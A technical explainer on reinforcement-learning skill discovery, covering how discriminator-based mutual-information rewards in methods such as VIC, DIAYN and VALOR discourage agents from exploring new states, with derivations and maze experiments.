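# Why discriminator rewards discourage exploration in skill discovery

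## Skills, discriminators and empowerment

Skill discovery is a branch of reinforcement learning in which an agent learns a range of behaviours before it has a task. Most methods reward the agent when a learned classifier, the discriminator, can identify the agent's current behaviour from the states it visits. Simulated robots have learned to run, hop and do backflips this way, without any task reward. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016), which presented the method, also reported that it tends to discourage the agent from exploring new states.

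### Learning without a task

In reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with an environment in a series of steps. At each step the environment is in some state s, such as a cell on a grid or the position and joint angles of a robot. The agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends on s and a. A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Usually a designer also supplies a reward, a number the agent receives after each step, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible over time.

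*Diversity Is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) lists several reasons why good rewards are hard to obtain. When rewards are sparse, the agent receives nothing until it reaches the goal by chance. In other settings, interaction takes almost no effort, but a person has to judge the results. It is also difficult to write a reward function that produces the intended behaviour. The paper therefore splits training into two stages. The agent first learns skills without a task reward, then uses them on whatever task it is given. It still needs some reward to learn from in the first stage, so the algorithm computes one from the agent's own experience.

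In this literature, a skill is a policy π(a|s,z) with the extra input z held fixed. The input z is a label, often a whole number from 1 to N. The algorithm draws z at the start of an episode, or of a shorter segment, and keeps it fixed until the end. Skill 3, for example, is whatever the policy does when z = 3. Before training, the labels have no meaning and all N skills may behave in the same aimless way, so the reward has to make them differ.

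### Mutual information

Gregor and colleagues wanted a set of skills that together reach many different end states, with each skill's own end state as predictable as possible. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a square room and has four skills. An observer who sees only the agent's final position can tell which skill it used if each skill walks to its own corner, but not if all four wander at random.

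Mutual information puts a number on this. It rests on entropy, H, which measures average uncertainty. With four equally likely labels, the uncertainty about the label before looking, H(Z), is log 4, or 2 bits. (Logarithms here are to base 2 unless the text says otherwise.) The uncertainty that remains after seeing the state is H(Z|S). The mutual information between skills and states is the difference, and the same quantity comes out with the roles exchanged:

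I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S) = H(S) − H(S|Z)

*Explore, Discover and Learn* (Campos, Trott and colleagues, 2020) calls the expression that starts from H(Z) the reverse form and the one that starts from H(S) the forward form. Skills score well in the reverse form when the label is easy to infer from the state, and in the forward form when the agent's states vary widely overall but little once the label is known.

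The two forms of the mutual information give the same value for a half-successful agent, in which skills 1 and 2 each go to their own corner and skills 3 and 4 both go to a third. In the reverse form, H(Z) is 2 bits. Half the time the observer can't tell which of two labels is correct, so H(Z|S) is 0.5 bits and the difference is 1.5 bits. In the forward form, the agent ends in the three corners with probabilities ¼, ¼ and ½, so H(S) is 1.5 bits. The label determines the corner, so H(S|Z) is 0 and the difference is again 1.5 bits.

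The reverse form requires an algorithm to estimate p(z|s), the probability of each label given a state. The forward form requires estimates of p(s|z) and of p(s), the overall distribution of states, which is hard to obtain because it averages over every skill. Most methods use the reverse form, and Campos and colleagues found only one earlier method, DADS, that used the forward form. Methods also differ in which states they use. Gregor and colleagues used the last state of each run, which favours skills that end in different places. Eysenbach and colleagues used every state along the way, which also favours skills that take different paths.

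### Empowerment

The idea of rewarding an agent for its control over the future is older than skill discovery. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, went looking for a utility function that would suit any animal or robot without redesign for each task. They borrowed one from communication theory. Treat the agent's actions as a signal it sends, and its later sensor reading as the signal it receives. Mutual information then measures how much the reading reveals about the actions, but the amount depends on how the agent picks its actions. Maximise over every possible way of picking them and the result is the capacity of the channel, a property of the agent's situation and no longer of its habits. Empowerment is that capacity, for a sequence of n actions and the sensor reading n steps later:

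E = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ)

An agent has zero empowerment if its hundred actions all lead to the same perceived result, and 1 bit if it can reliably bring about two distinguishable results. On an endless grid where the agent can step in four directions or stay put, it can reach 5 cells in one step and 13 in two, so its empowerment is log 5 (about 2.3 bits) for one step and log 13 (about 3.7 bits) for two. Klyubin and colleagues put a box on the grid. If the agent can push the box, its five-step empowerment rises from 5.93 bits to as much as 7.79 near the box, because it controls the box's position as well as its own. The gain disappears if the agent cannot sense the box.

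The definition of empowerment therefore includes perception. *Empowerment*, a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, gives the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. This control adds nothing to the patient's empowerment unless the patient perceives some result of the firing.

Empowerment was hard to compute because the standard procedure, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, works by enumeration, which is infeasible for states such as camera images. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with an approximation that neural networks could learn from samples. They kept Klyubin's action sequences, which the agent fixes in advance and follows without reacting to what happens. Gregor and colleagues replaced these sequences with policies, which let the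 agent react along the way. In a noisy 25-by-25 grid of four rooms, fixed sequences of 25 actions gave control over the equivalent of 4.7 states, while reactive policies gave control over the equivalent of 45.9.

With that change, the agent's choice is a choice of skill. But the mutual information of a particular set of skills is still not empowerment as Klyubin and colleagues defined it, which is the most that any set could achieve from a given starting state. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) call this maximum "potential" empowerment, and call the mutual information that a given set of skills achieves from that state "effective" empowerment. In their example, a hiker who climbs to a peak from which many trails lead down raises potential empowerment, while walking down different trails on different days is effective empowerment. Skill discovery trains agents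 to increase effective empowerment. A low score for a set of skills may therefore mean that the starting state offers little control, or only that the agent has not yet learned to use the control available there. Below, "empowerment" alone means potential empowerment.

### The discriminator and its reward

To maximise the reverse form, an algorithm needs p(z|s), and nobody knows it. It depends on the environment and on everything the current policy does. The way round this is a bound from Barber and Agakov, in *The IM Algorithm*, a 2003 paper on sending information through noisy channels. Written out as an average over labels and the states they lead to, the mutual information is

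I(S;Z) = E[log p(z|s) − log p(z)]

Now bring in any other distribution over labels, q(z|s), by adding and subtracting its logarithm:

I(S;Z) = E[log q(z|s) − log p(z)] + E[log p(z|s) − log q(z|s)]

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the substitute, averaged over states. A divergence of this kind is never negative. Drop it, and what remains can only be too small:

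I(S;Z) ≥ E[log q(z|s) − log p(z)]

This is the variational lower bound. Everything on its right-hand side is known, because the designer chooses p(z) and q is a neural network, called the discriminator, that takes a state and outputs a probability for each label. The bound falls short of the true mutual information by exactly the average divergence, so it equals the mutual information when q matches p(z|s) in every state the skills visit. Some theoretical work assumes this match. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026), for example, treats the discriminator as optimal throughout.

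The quantity inside the average serves as the reward for a single state:

r = log q(z|s) − log p(z)

Eysenbach and colleagues fix p(z) so that all labels are equally likely. Gregor and colleagues had also tried learning it. Eysenbach and colleagues tested the learned version on a simulated running robot and found that it soon sampled only a handful of skills, because the more distinct skills were sampled more often and so only they got the practice to improve. Eysenbach and colleagues also reward the policy for acting as randomly as it can while keeping its skills recognisable, which many later methods don't do.

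In each round of training, the algorithm draws a label, say 3, and the policy acts for twenty steps with 3 as an extra input. The current discriminator takes in the resulting states and outputs a probability for each label. The reward is the log of the probability it gives to label 3, minus log p(3), and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase this reward. The discriminator then trains on the same states by ordinary supervised learning, with the drawn label as the correct answer, so that it gives label 3 a higher probability in those states.

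*Learning More Skills Through Optimistic Exploration* (Strouse, Baumli et al., 2021) compares this setup to a cooperative communication game in which the policy encodes a label in its movements and the discriminator decodes it. Both objectives improve when the discriminator decodes the label correctly. However, the policy's reward is based on the discriminator's current estimate of p(z|s), not the true p(z|s).

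With four equally likely skills, −log p(z) is always 2 bits, so the reward depends only on the probability the discriminator assigns to the skill being run.

| Probability given to the true skill | Skill reward, in bits |
|---|---|
| 1 (confident and right) | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.85 |
| 0.25 (an even guess) | 0 |
| 0.01 (confident and wrong) | −4.64 |

The reward in any state is at most log N, here 2 bits, and skills reach this maximum as soon as the discriminator can tell them apart with certainty. In the grid-world test of Gregor and colleagues, which had 30 options, the maximum was log 30, about 4.9 bits. The reward has no lower limit because the logarithm falls without bound as the probability assigned to the correct skill approaches zero. A reward near zero is harder to interpret because the skills may really overlap in that state (aleatoric uncertainty), or the discriminator may have had too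 little data on it (epistemic uncertainty).

### Counting skills and measuring coverage

The average reward over many runs also shows roughly how many skills the agent has. Strouse and colleagues define the effective number of skills as 2 to the power of the average reward in bits. An average of 2 bits means four skills and an average of 0 means one, however many labels there are. With a well-trained discriminator, the agent that sends two of its four skills to the same corner gets 2 bits on each of skills 1 and 2 and 1 bit on each of the others. Its average is 1.5 bits, so its effective number of skills is about 2.8, a little under three because it visits the three corners unevenly.

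Gregor and colleagues interpreted the average reward as the logarithm of the number of options open to the agent, "that is, the empowerment". This is too generous, because a given set of skills may not be the best possible set, a distinction drawn later. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) states that the discriminator's estimate is at most the mutual information of the skills, which is at most the empowerment of the state they start from. The estimate can therefore fall below the empowerment because the discriminator underestimates the mutual information or because the skills are not the best possible set, and a low estimate alone does not show which.

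The phrase "effective number of skills" has two meanings. Eysenbach and colleagues use it for the exponential of H(Z), which measures how many skill labels an algorithm still samples, regardless of what the skills do. *VendiRL* (Lintunen, 2025) calculates it from the similarity between trajectories. By that measure, eight untrained skills in a small two-dimensional world scored 2.6 and eight skills trained to maximize mutual information scored 7.6, so the reward does make skills more distinct, at least in easy environments.

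People who intend to use the skills usually also care about state coverage, the share of reachable states that the skills visit. There is no single way to measure it. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) samples 48 skills, runs each for a fixed time and reports the fraction of grid cells that a simulated four-legged robot enters. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) tries every chain of a given number of skills in a four-room world and counts the distinct final states, which gives credit to short skills that combine well. Because these measures differ, percentages from the two papers are not comparable.

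Coverage matters because a designer who does not yet know where the goal will be wants skills that go everywhere, so that some skill or sequence of skills ends up close to it. If every skill stays in the first room, a controller that chooses among them can do little to reach a goal in the fourth. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* (2025) gives poor coverage as a reason why skills learned from mutual information may serve later tasks badly. Eysenbach and colleagues set out to have their skills "collectively explore large parts of the state space", and they prove that on a grid world the optimum of their full objective, including the reward for random actions, divides all the states evenly among the skills.

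The skill reward alone does not require skills to travel far. Four skills that reliably stop in four neighbouring cells earn the full 2 bits, the same as four skills that cross the room to its corners.

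## 2016 to 2019: the exploration problem is noticed

Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC) has two versions. Explicit VIC is the scheme described above, with labels, a discriminator and a skill reward. Gregor and colleagues found that it was hard to train and discouraged exploration, so they designed implicit VIC, which has no labels, to deal with both problems. Most later researchers still built on explicit VIC. Two papers from 2018 made it easier to train, but neither rewarded the agent for reaching new states.

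### Two difficulties with explicit VIC

Explicit VIC gives the skill reward only at the end of a run, based on the final state. In the 30-skill test mentioned earlier, the agent moved around a small open grid. It could move in four directions or stay put, and after each step it had a 20% chance of being pushed in a random direction. Each learned skill ended in its own small area of the grid.

That experiment used simple linear functions. When Gregor and colleagues used neural networks instead, training failed. They suspected the cause was the reward, which was noisy and kept changing. Updating the discriminator changes the policy's reward, and updating the policy changes the states the discriminator learns from. The networks learned once the researchers trained them in turns, keeping the discriminator fixed while the policy learned, then keeping the policy fixed while the discriminator learned.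 When they replaced the short list of labels with a continuous range, only some runs succeeded.

The other difficulty was exploration. The agent should seek out new states, since they might belong to skills it does not have yet. But the discriminator has not been trained on a state the agent reaches for the first time, so it probably predicts the wrong label. The agent then receives a low reward, and the policy learns to avoid the state. Suppose the four-skill agent goes through a door for the first time while following skill 3, and the discriminator gives label 3 a probability of 0.01 there. The reward is −4.64 bits, compared with 2 bits for staying in skill 3's usual corner. After enough visits, the discriminator would learn to associate the new room with skill 3, and the reward there would also reach 2 bits, but the low initial reward has already made the policy less likely to return.

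Gregor and colleagues wrote that explicit VIC "seems to fail to push into new state regions", but reported no measurements of the failure. Their explanation was that the reward and the policy have to match, and in a new region they do not match yet. They did not attribute the failure to the objective, which is highest when the agent has the most control. Campos and colleagues derived the penalty in 2020, and Strouse and colleagues named it "pessimistic exploration" in 2021.

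Later experiments with explicit VIC fit this description, though they do not isolate the cause. In *Relative Variational Intrinsic Control*, Baumli, Warde-Farley and colleagues (2020) used it to train 16 skills from images. On Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, the skills ended in different poses but rarely opened the arm. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the skills divided up the top of the screen but often did nothing when the researchers started them at the bottom. The bottom of that screen is hard to reach during training, so the game is weak evidence about the discriminator. Baumli and colleagues explained the arm result more simply, saying that the agent could satisfy the objective without opening the arm. Sixteen folded poses are enough for the maximum reward if the discriminator can tell them apart.

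### Implicit VIC: actions in place of labels

Implicit VIC treats the agent's own sequence of actions as the skill. It uses two networks. The acting policy, πᵖ, chooses each action from what the agent has observed so far. The inference network, π^q, has the same observations plus the final one, x_f, and estimates which action the agent took at each step. Training repeats four steps:

1. The acting policy runs until the trajectory ends.
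2. The inference network learns, by supervised learning, to give a higher probability to the actions the agent took, given where it ended.
3. The algorithm adds up a reward over the steps: r = Σ [log π^q(aₜ | observations, x_f) − log πᵖ(aₜ | observations)].
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the acting policy to increase r.

Each term in the sum measures how much the ending reveals about one action. Suppose the acting policy chooses among five equally likely actions at a junction and goes right. If only a right turn leads to the room where the agent ended, the inference network can give "right" a probability near 1, and the reward for that step is about 2.3 bits (log₂ 5). If all five actions would have led to the same ending, the ending does not help the network predict the action, and the reward is 0.

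Implicit VIC is easier to learn because actions have a fixed meaning, so the inference network can learn from any run, even a random one, how the agent reached its final state. A label such as "3" means nothing until the policy gives it a meaning. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (Kwon, 2020) explains the gain with the forward form, H(S) − H(S|Z). In explicit VIC, the agent has to learn both to spread out its final states and to make each label's final state predictable. In implicit VIC, the skill is the whole trajectory, which includes the final state, so H(S|Z) is zero by definition and the agent only has to spread out its final states. There is also no preset number of skills N, and so no ceiling of log N.

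Gregor and colleagues also added an exploratory update. The agent follows its policy with some added randomness, such as an occasional random action, and only the inference network trains on the result. The network therefore learns from unfamiliar final states, while the low rewards for those states do not affect the policy. If the policy later ends in one of these states, the network is better able to identify the skill. However, the update does not reward novelty, and it covers only the states that a slightly randomised policy reaches.

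The main test was a 25-by-25 grid divided into four rooms with narrow doors, this time without random pushes. After T random actions, an agent is typically about √T cells from its start, so 25 random steps take it about five cells and rarely into another room. The trained agent went straight through the doors, and its end points were spread almost evenly over the cells within its reach. Gregor and colleagues estimated its average empowerment at 6.0 nats (about 8.7 bits), which corresponds to e^6.0, or about 403, reachable states. The figure of 45.9 given earlier comes from a noisy grid of the same size.

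An agent trained on this kind of reward can therefore learn to cross between rooms. It is less clear which change made the difference, because Gregor and colleagues reported no run of explicit VIC on this grid and no run of implicit VIC without the exploratory update. They also measured end points from starting positions all over the grid, so we don't know how well the agent would do if it always started in one corner. Kwon later found that the implicit reward is biased in environments with randomness, as discussed below.

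### DIAYN: a reward in every state, and random actions

*Diversity Is All You Need* (DIAYN), by Eysenbach and colleagues, kept the labels. Two of its changes to VIC affect exploration. It gives the skill reward in every state, and it encourages random actions.

Rewarding the policy in every state gives it far more feedback. Achiam, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms*, compared DIAYN with VIC and a method of their own, and found that DIAYN learned fastest for this reason. The extra feedback does not make new states more attractive, because a trajectory through ten new states can bring ten low rewards instead of one. Eysenbach and colleagues reasoned that the reward is never negative as long as the discriminator does better than chance, but a discriminator with no data on a state may well do worse than chance.

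However, a reinforcement learning agent maximises its total reward, so it will accept low rewards for a while if higher ones follow. Eysenbach and colleagues tested this with an agent that started in a hallway leading to a large room. The skills overlapped in the hallway and separated in the room. The agent can learn to do this only after it has reached the room often enough for the discriminator to recognise skills there.

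The random actions come from a second term in the objective:

I(S;Z) + H(A|S,Z)

H(A|S,Z) is the uncertainty about the next action when the state and the label are known. DIAYN trains its policy with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that adds a reward for random actions to any other reward. Eysenbach and colleagues gave this added reward a weight of 0.1. They reasoned that a skill that acts randomly will drift, so it stays recognisable only if it keeps well away from the other skills. For example, four skills in four neighbouring cells would keep straying into each other's cells and lose reward.

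They tested different weights on a point moving inside a two-dimensional box. With a small weight, the skills travelled far in different directions but left large parts of the box unvisited. With a larger weight, the skills visited a wider variety of states, and with a still larger one, they became hard to tell apart.

The box had no inner walls. Random actions help much less when the only way out of a room is a doorway, because they can be just as random in a corner as in a room the agent has never seen. With five actions, the entropy term is at most log 5 per step wherever the agent is, so it doesn't reward heading for the door. *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching* (2019) also notes that algorithms with this term maximise entropy over actions, not over states. Independent random steps also tend to cancel out. By the √T rule, an agent needs about 100 of them to get ten cells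 away, and it then has to hit a narrow gap in the wall.

*A Max-Min Entropy Framework for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tests the entropy term by itself. The experimenters ran soft actor-critic in a four-room maze with zero reward and counted the squares it visited, averaging over 30 runs. It stopped finding new squares after about 300,000 steps, while an untrained policy that chose every action uniformly at random kept finding them. In theory, soft actor-critic should learn this uniform policy when the reward is zero, so the fault lay in its learned approximation. The experiment had no skills or discriminator, so it tested only the part of DIAYN meant to encourage exploration.

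Evidence from simulated robots is mixed. Eysenbach and colleagues reported that Half Cheetah, a two-legged running robot, learned to run in both directions and do flips. Božić, Tadić and Nikolić (2022), in *Intrinsically motivated option learning*, repeated the experiment with the original training settings and 50 skills. They succeeded with Hopper, a one-legged robot, whose skills included striding forwards, hopping backwards and tiptoeing in place. On Half Cheetah, none of the 50 skills made the robot travel. It held still in different poses, sometimes on its back, and the discriminator identified the skills well.

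Božić and colleagues link the difference to how episodes end. Hopper's episode stops when it falls, so it has to keep its balance to keep earning rewards. Half Cheetah's episode continues after a fall, and its 17-dimensional state allows many distinguishable poses, any of which an untrained robot could fall into by accident. Božić and colleagues could not explain the conflict with the original result, but their runs show that a discriminator can score well on skills that have explored almost nothing.

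### VALOR and the curriculum

VALOR, the method Achiam and colleagues introduced, makes such still poses useless. Its discriminator, which they call a decoder, receives the changes between 11 evenly spaced observations from a whole run, but not the actions. An agent that stands still produces only zeros whatever its pose, so it has to move to be recognised. Achiam and colleagues wanted to encourage ways of moving, such as "move in a circle", instead of skills that head for a particular place. But a small circle near the start can be as recognisable as a long journey.

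Their paper also introduced a curriculum, a schedule that makes training harder in stages, and applied it to VIC and DIAYN as well as VALOR. All three methods trained poorly with many labels. Achiam and colleagues used 1,000 runs for each policy update, which is about 125 runs per label with 8 labels but only about 16 with 64. They therefore began with a small number of labels, K, and raised it each time the discriminator's probability for the correct label reached about 0.86, a threshold they called fairly arbitrary:

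K ← min(int(1.5K + 1), K_max)

Here "int" drops any fraction and K_max is a limit set in advance. Starting from 8 labels with a limit of 64, K would increase to 13, 20, 31, 47 and then 64. The discriminator's score drops after each increase because the new labels do not mean anything yet, then recovers.

On Half Cheetah, agents trained with the curriculum mastered 64 labels substantially faster than agents that had all 64 from the start. Achiam and colleagues found the same pattern for VIC and DIAYN. Results also varied less between repeated runs with the curriculum.

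The skills themselves showed no large or consistent change in diversity, as measured by how far Half Cheetah and two other robots travelled. The range of final positions grew slightly for Half Cheetah, and the range of distances shrank slightly for Ant, a four-legged robot. On a humanoid "toddler" with 335 numbers in its state, the curriculum had reached only 40 labels after 15,000 training rounds, and the movements looked unnatural.

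Agents learned the most behaviours when controlling a simple point moving in two dimensions. With K_max at 1,024, they learned hundreds that the discriminator could tell apart. Achiam and colleagues warned that this did not necessarily mean a wider range of behaviour, since the agent may only have divided what it could already do into finer categories. They also noticed that a more powerful discriminator more easily detected tiny differences between runs.

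The curriculum keeps the discriminator accurate enough to give a useful reward, which addresses the training difficulty that Gregor and colleagues met. It does not address their exploration problem, and an accurate discriminator may even make that problem worse. *Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance* (2023) points out that once the discriminator can distinguish the skills, the agent receives more reward in known states than in new ones.

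Adding labels could still push skills outwards if the familiar area filled up. On a grid, nine cells can hold at most nine perfectly distinguishable final states, so a tenth skill would get more reward by ending outside them. When positions are continuous and the discriminator detects tiny differences, there is nearly always room for another skill close to the start. Achiam and colleagues reported that agents in complex environments used their labels this way, "tiling a narrow volume of the state space".

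## 2020: why the reward favours familiar states

Gregor and colleagues had described the exploration penalty in words, and in 2020 Campos and colleagues derived it from the reward formula. With N skills, a skill can receive a reward of up to log N in a state the agent has already visited, but receives 0 in a state the agent has never visited. They also trained skills in simple mazes, and in one maze most of the skills never left the first room.

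Campos and colleagues studied the problems that arise when researchers adapt the empowerment objective to current learning algorithms, rather than the limits of the objective itself. An agent that maximises empowerment should head for the states where it will have the most control once it has learned to use them. They argued that the usual approximations instead make the agent practise what it can already do.

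### The reverse form

In the reverse form, the discriminator approximates the unknown p(z|s) and learns from the agent's own runs. It learns what share of the current policy π's visits to state s occur under label z, which Campos and colleagues write as ρ_π(z|s). If skill 3 accounts for 80 of the 100 visits to a cell, ρ_π(3|s) is 0.8 there.

To keep training errors out of the argument, they assume that the discriminator matches these shares perfectly. With N equally likely skills, −log p(z) is log N, so the reward is

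r(s,z) = log ρ_π(z|s) + log N

If only skill z visits a state, its share of the visits is 1 and the reward is log 1 + log N = log N, the maximum. In a state that no skill has visited, the share is 0/0, which is undefined. Campos and colleagues assume that each label then has probability 1/N, so the reward is log(1/N) + log N = 0.

Gregor and colleagues had attributed the low reward in new states to a discriminator that guesses wrongly because it has not yet trained on them. In this derivation, the discriminator is right about everything the agent has done, and the reward is still lower in new states. Training it for longer on the same data would not help. Suppose ten skills each have their own corner, and all of them move at once to separate new rooms. The true mutual information stays at log 10, but the reward drops to 0 until the discriminator has trained on the new visits.

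The mutual information in this example is also no higher after the move than before, so the objective itself may not require exploration at all. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives a five-state example in which the skills that maximise DIAYN's objective go to states that only identify the skill and skip states that hold information about the environment.

Campos and colleagues also considered giving the discriminator an extra "background" class for states that no skill has visited. The discriminator would no longer have to assign these states to skills without evidence, but the extra class would take probability away from every skill. With ten skills, if the background class gets 0.99 and the skills share the remaining 0.01 equally, each skill gets 0.001 and the reward is ln 0.001 + ln 10, about −4.6 nats. (The worked figures from here on use natural logarithms,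 so the maximum reward for ten skills is ln 10, about 2.30 nats.) As the probability left for the skills approaches zero, the reward goes to minus infinity. The better the discriminator is at recognising unfamiliar states, the larger the penalty for visiting them. Earlier methods had no background class, so this problem applies to an obvious fix rather than to those methods.

### The forward form

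The forward form rewards a skill for reaching states that are likely under that skill and unlikely on average over all skills. Methods that use it replace p(s|z) with ρ_π(s|z), the share of its time that skill z spends in state s, and p(s) with the average of these shares:

r(s,z) = log ρ_π(s|z) − log [(1/N) Σᵢ ρ_π(s|zᵢ)]

Moving the N out of the average gives

r(s,z) = log [ρ_π(s|z) / Σᵢ ρ_π(s|zᵢ)] + log N

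The fraction in brackets is skill z's share of all visits to s. It equals ρ_π(z|s), so the reward is the same as in the reverse form, and it is still log N in a state that only skill z visits. In an unseen state, every term of the fraction is zero. Campos and colleagues add a small number ε to each term and let it shrink to zero. The fraction becomes ε/(Nε), or 1/N, and the reward is 0. Adding the same ε for every skill amounts to the even guess again, because it treats all skills as equally likely to visit the state.

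They illustrate the result on a small grid with two skills that always start from the central tile. Each skill earns the maximum reward, ln 2 (about 0.69 nats), on tiles that only it visits. It earns nothing on tiles that neither skill has reached, or on tiles where both spend equal time, such as those near the start.

The two forms can give different rewards when a trained model replaces the perfect estimates. *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a paper on generating training data for robots, analyses a forward reward that compares a learned model of p(s|z) with how often the policy visits each state. The model has trained only on visited states, so it gives new states a low probability. The reward is therefore highest just outside the familiar area, in states that the agent rarely visits but the model still predicts well. This could move skills outwards in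 small steps, though Yang and colleagues regard it as another bias towards what the agent already does. In the version that Campos and colleagues analyse, the reward can't exceed log N in any state, because one model supplies both the numerator and the denominator.

Yang and colleagues also analyse the case where the agent has a task. Its total reward is the task reward plus β times the skill reward, where β is a weight the designer chooses. Suppose a robot arm earns a task reward only when it finishes the task. Moving from a familiar state to an unseen one immediately lowers its total reward by β log N, while the task reward does not change until the arm first succeeds. The arm therefore learns to avoid new states, including those that lead to success.

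### How the penalty fades with visits

The derivation covers only two cases, a state with no visits and a state that plainly belongs to one skill. A simple counting rule fills in the steps between them. This is an illustration, not a model of any particular discriminator. Suppose there are ten skills and only one of them has visited a certain state, n times. The discriminator starts with one imaginary visit from each skill, so it gives the visiting skill a probability of

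q = (n + 1)/(n + 10)

The reward for that skill is ln q + ln 10.

| Earlier visits, n | Probability q | Reward, in nats | Shortfall from the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 2.30 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 1.70 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 1.70 | 0.60 |
| 90 | 0.91 | 2.21 | 0.09 |

Over its first ten visits, the skill collects about 11.6 nats in the new state, whereas ten visits to a familiar state at the ceiling would have yielded 23.0. The reward per visit in the new state eventually comes close to that in the familiar one, but only if the agent keeps returning while the reward is lower. Strouse and colleagues make the same point about epistemic uncertainty, noting that the agent can raise the reward by revisiting the same states without changing its behaviour there. However, the low early rewards make those visits less likely.

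The state also becomes less rewarding for the other nine skills. After ten visits by the first skill, the discriminator gives each of the others a probability of 1/20, so another skill that enters the state receives −0.69 nats. After 90 visits, it receives −2.30 nats. This penalty is appropriate once skills have settled in separate places, but early on, one skill's chance visits can discourage the others from following it into a new area.

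A neural network generalises across states, so ten visits to one spot can also raise the reward in neighbouring spots. The penalty may therefore fade faster than in the table, which counts visits to each cell separately. A discriminator that trains only on recent runs may also become less accurate at predicting the skill from a state that the agent has stopped visiting, and the reward there would fall again.

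### Ten skills in a maze

Campos and colleagues tested the existing methods in two-dimensional mazes. They avoided simulated robots, which can fail to learn good skills just because they are hard to control. The agent observed its own position and moved up to 0.95 units in each direction per step, for 50 steps. It couldn't see the walls and had to learn where they were from experience. Each agent learned 10 skills, and the researchers plotted 20 runs of each skill.

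For the reverse form, they used a variant of VIC that keeps p(z) fixed and gives the skill reward in every state. This amounts to DIAYN with the weight on random actions set to zero. For the forward form, they used a variant of DADS that models which states each skill visits instead of how the state changes from one step to the next. They trained both methods with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and tuned the settings separately for each. Both still included a small bonus for random actions, to stop the policies from becoming predictable too early.

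The hardest maze was 10 units by 10, with narrow passages between its parts. With either method, most of the skills ended up in different areas of the first room. Campos and colleagues compared the trained skills with those of an untrained policy, which had the same network but random weights, running each untrained skill 100 times. Training had divided the area that the untrained policy already covered among the skills, without enlarging it. In a simpler 5-by-5 maze, neither method produced a skill that reached the right-hand side.

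A third test used a corridor 12 units long. The agent started in the centre in one version and towards the left end in the other. It moved 0.95 units per step and could travel the whole length in 13 steps, so it had ample time to reach every part from either start. Campos and colleagues reasoned that moving the start should have little effect on which skills are worth learning. But each method found completely different skills in the two versions. The skills evidently depended more on where the agent happened to wander early in training than on what it was able to do.

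These results are plotted trajectories without coverage percentages. The failures are large enough to see in the plots, but their cause is less clear. Ten skills that settle in ten parts of the first room can already earn close to the maximum reward, so leaving would earn them little more even if new states carried no penalty. Božić and colleagues prefer this explanation, and wrote in a reply to the derivation that relating empowerment to exploration "requires a more careful approach". If DIAYN's aimless behaviour is an exploration problem at all, they attribute it to the constant high reward, which gives the agent little incentive to look further.

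The 10-by-10 maze is also hard for reasons unrelated to the skill reward. Campos and colleagues could not explore it effectively even with state marginal matching, an algorithm that aims to spread an agent's visits evenly over all states. The same algorithm explored the 5-by-5 maze well enough for their method, which explores before it learns skills, to spread skills across the whole maze. The older methods' failure in the smaller maze is therefore better evidence against their reward, although either the penalty or the ceiling could explain it.

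### Does a discriminator guess evenly in new states?

The reward of 0 for new states depends on the discriminator guessing evenly among the skills, but a neural network may not guess evenly where it has no data. The trained models that Campos and colleagues plotted often didn't. In the 10-by-10 maze, the reverse-form discriminator divided the plane into one region per skill, and these regions extended into places the agent had never visited. If skill 3's region extends into an unvisited room, skill 3 earns a reward of nearly log N on its first visit there.

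With the forward form, some skills had their highest reward in an unexplored part of the maze. Campos and colleagues acknowledged that this went against the intuition behind their analysis, and attributed it to their choice of a Gaussian, or bell curve, to model each skill's states. Suppose two skills move along a line and are modelled by bell curves centred at −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 1. At +1, the second skill's share is 0.88 and its reward is 0.57 nats. At +5, far beyond where either skill usually goes, its share is over 0.999 and its reward is 0.69 nats, the ceiling for two skills. The share is so high because, although both curves are almost zero there, the first skill's is thousands of times lower.

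A theorem by Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) suggests that confident guesses far from the data are common. The theorem, from *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, applies to classifiers built from rectified linear units (ReLU), a standard component that Campos and colleagues also used. Such a network is made up of linear pieces. An input that moves away from the origin in a straight line eventually enters one last piece and stays in it. From then on, the score of each label changes at a constant rate, and the probability of the label whose score grows fastest approaches 1. Hein and colleagues proved that this happens in almost every direction, under a mild condition on the network's weights.

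The theorem describes how the network behaves as inputs move arbitrarily far from the data. A maze is only a few units wide, so the theorem does not establish how confident the network is in a nearby unvisited room. It also does not cover every classifier. Hein and colleagues proved that radial basis function networks, which base their output on the distance to training examples, return to nearly even probabilities far from the data, as the derivation assumes. The opposite tendency is not limited to ReLU networks, however. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) measured a network built from GELU, a smoother unit, and found that its output also diverged on both sides of its training data.

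Discriminators that work from images may come closer to the even guess. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained image and text models on eight datasets and tested them on inputs increasingly unlike the training data. The predictions tended towards the best constant guess a model could make without looking at the input. For a classifier, this is the frequency of each label in the training data, so with ten equally likely skills, each label would get 0.1 and the skill reward would be 0. Kang and colleagues explain that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in the later layers, so the constants built into the network determine most of the output. They found exceptions, such as images altered to fool the classifier, and did not test skill discriminators.

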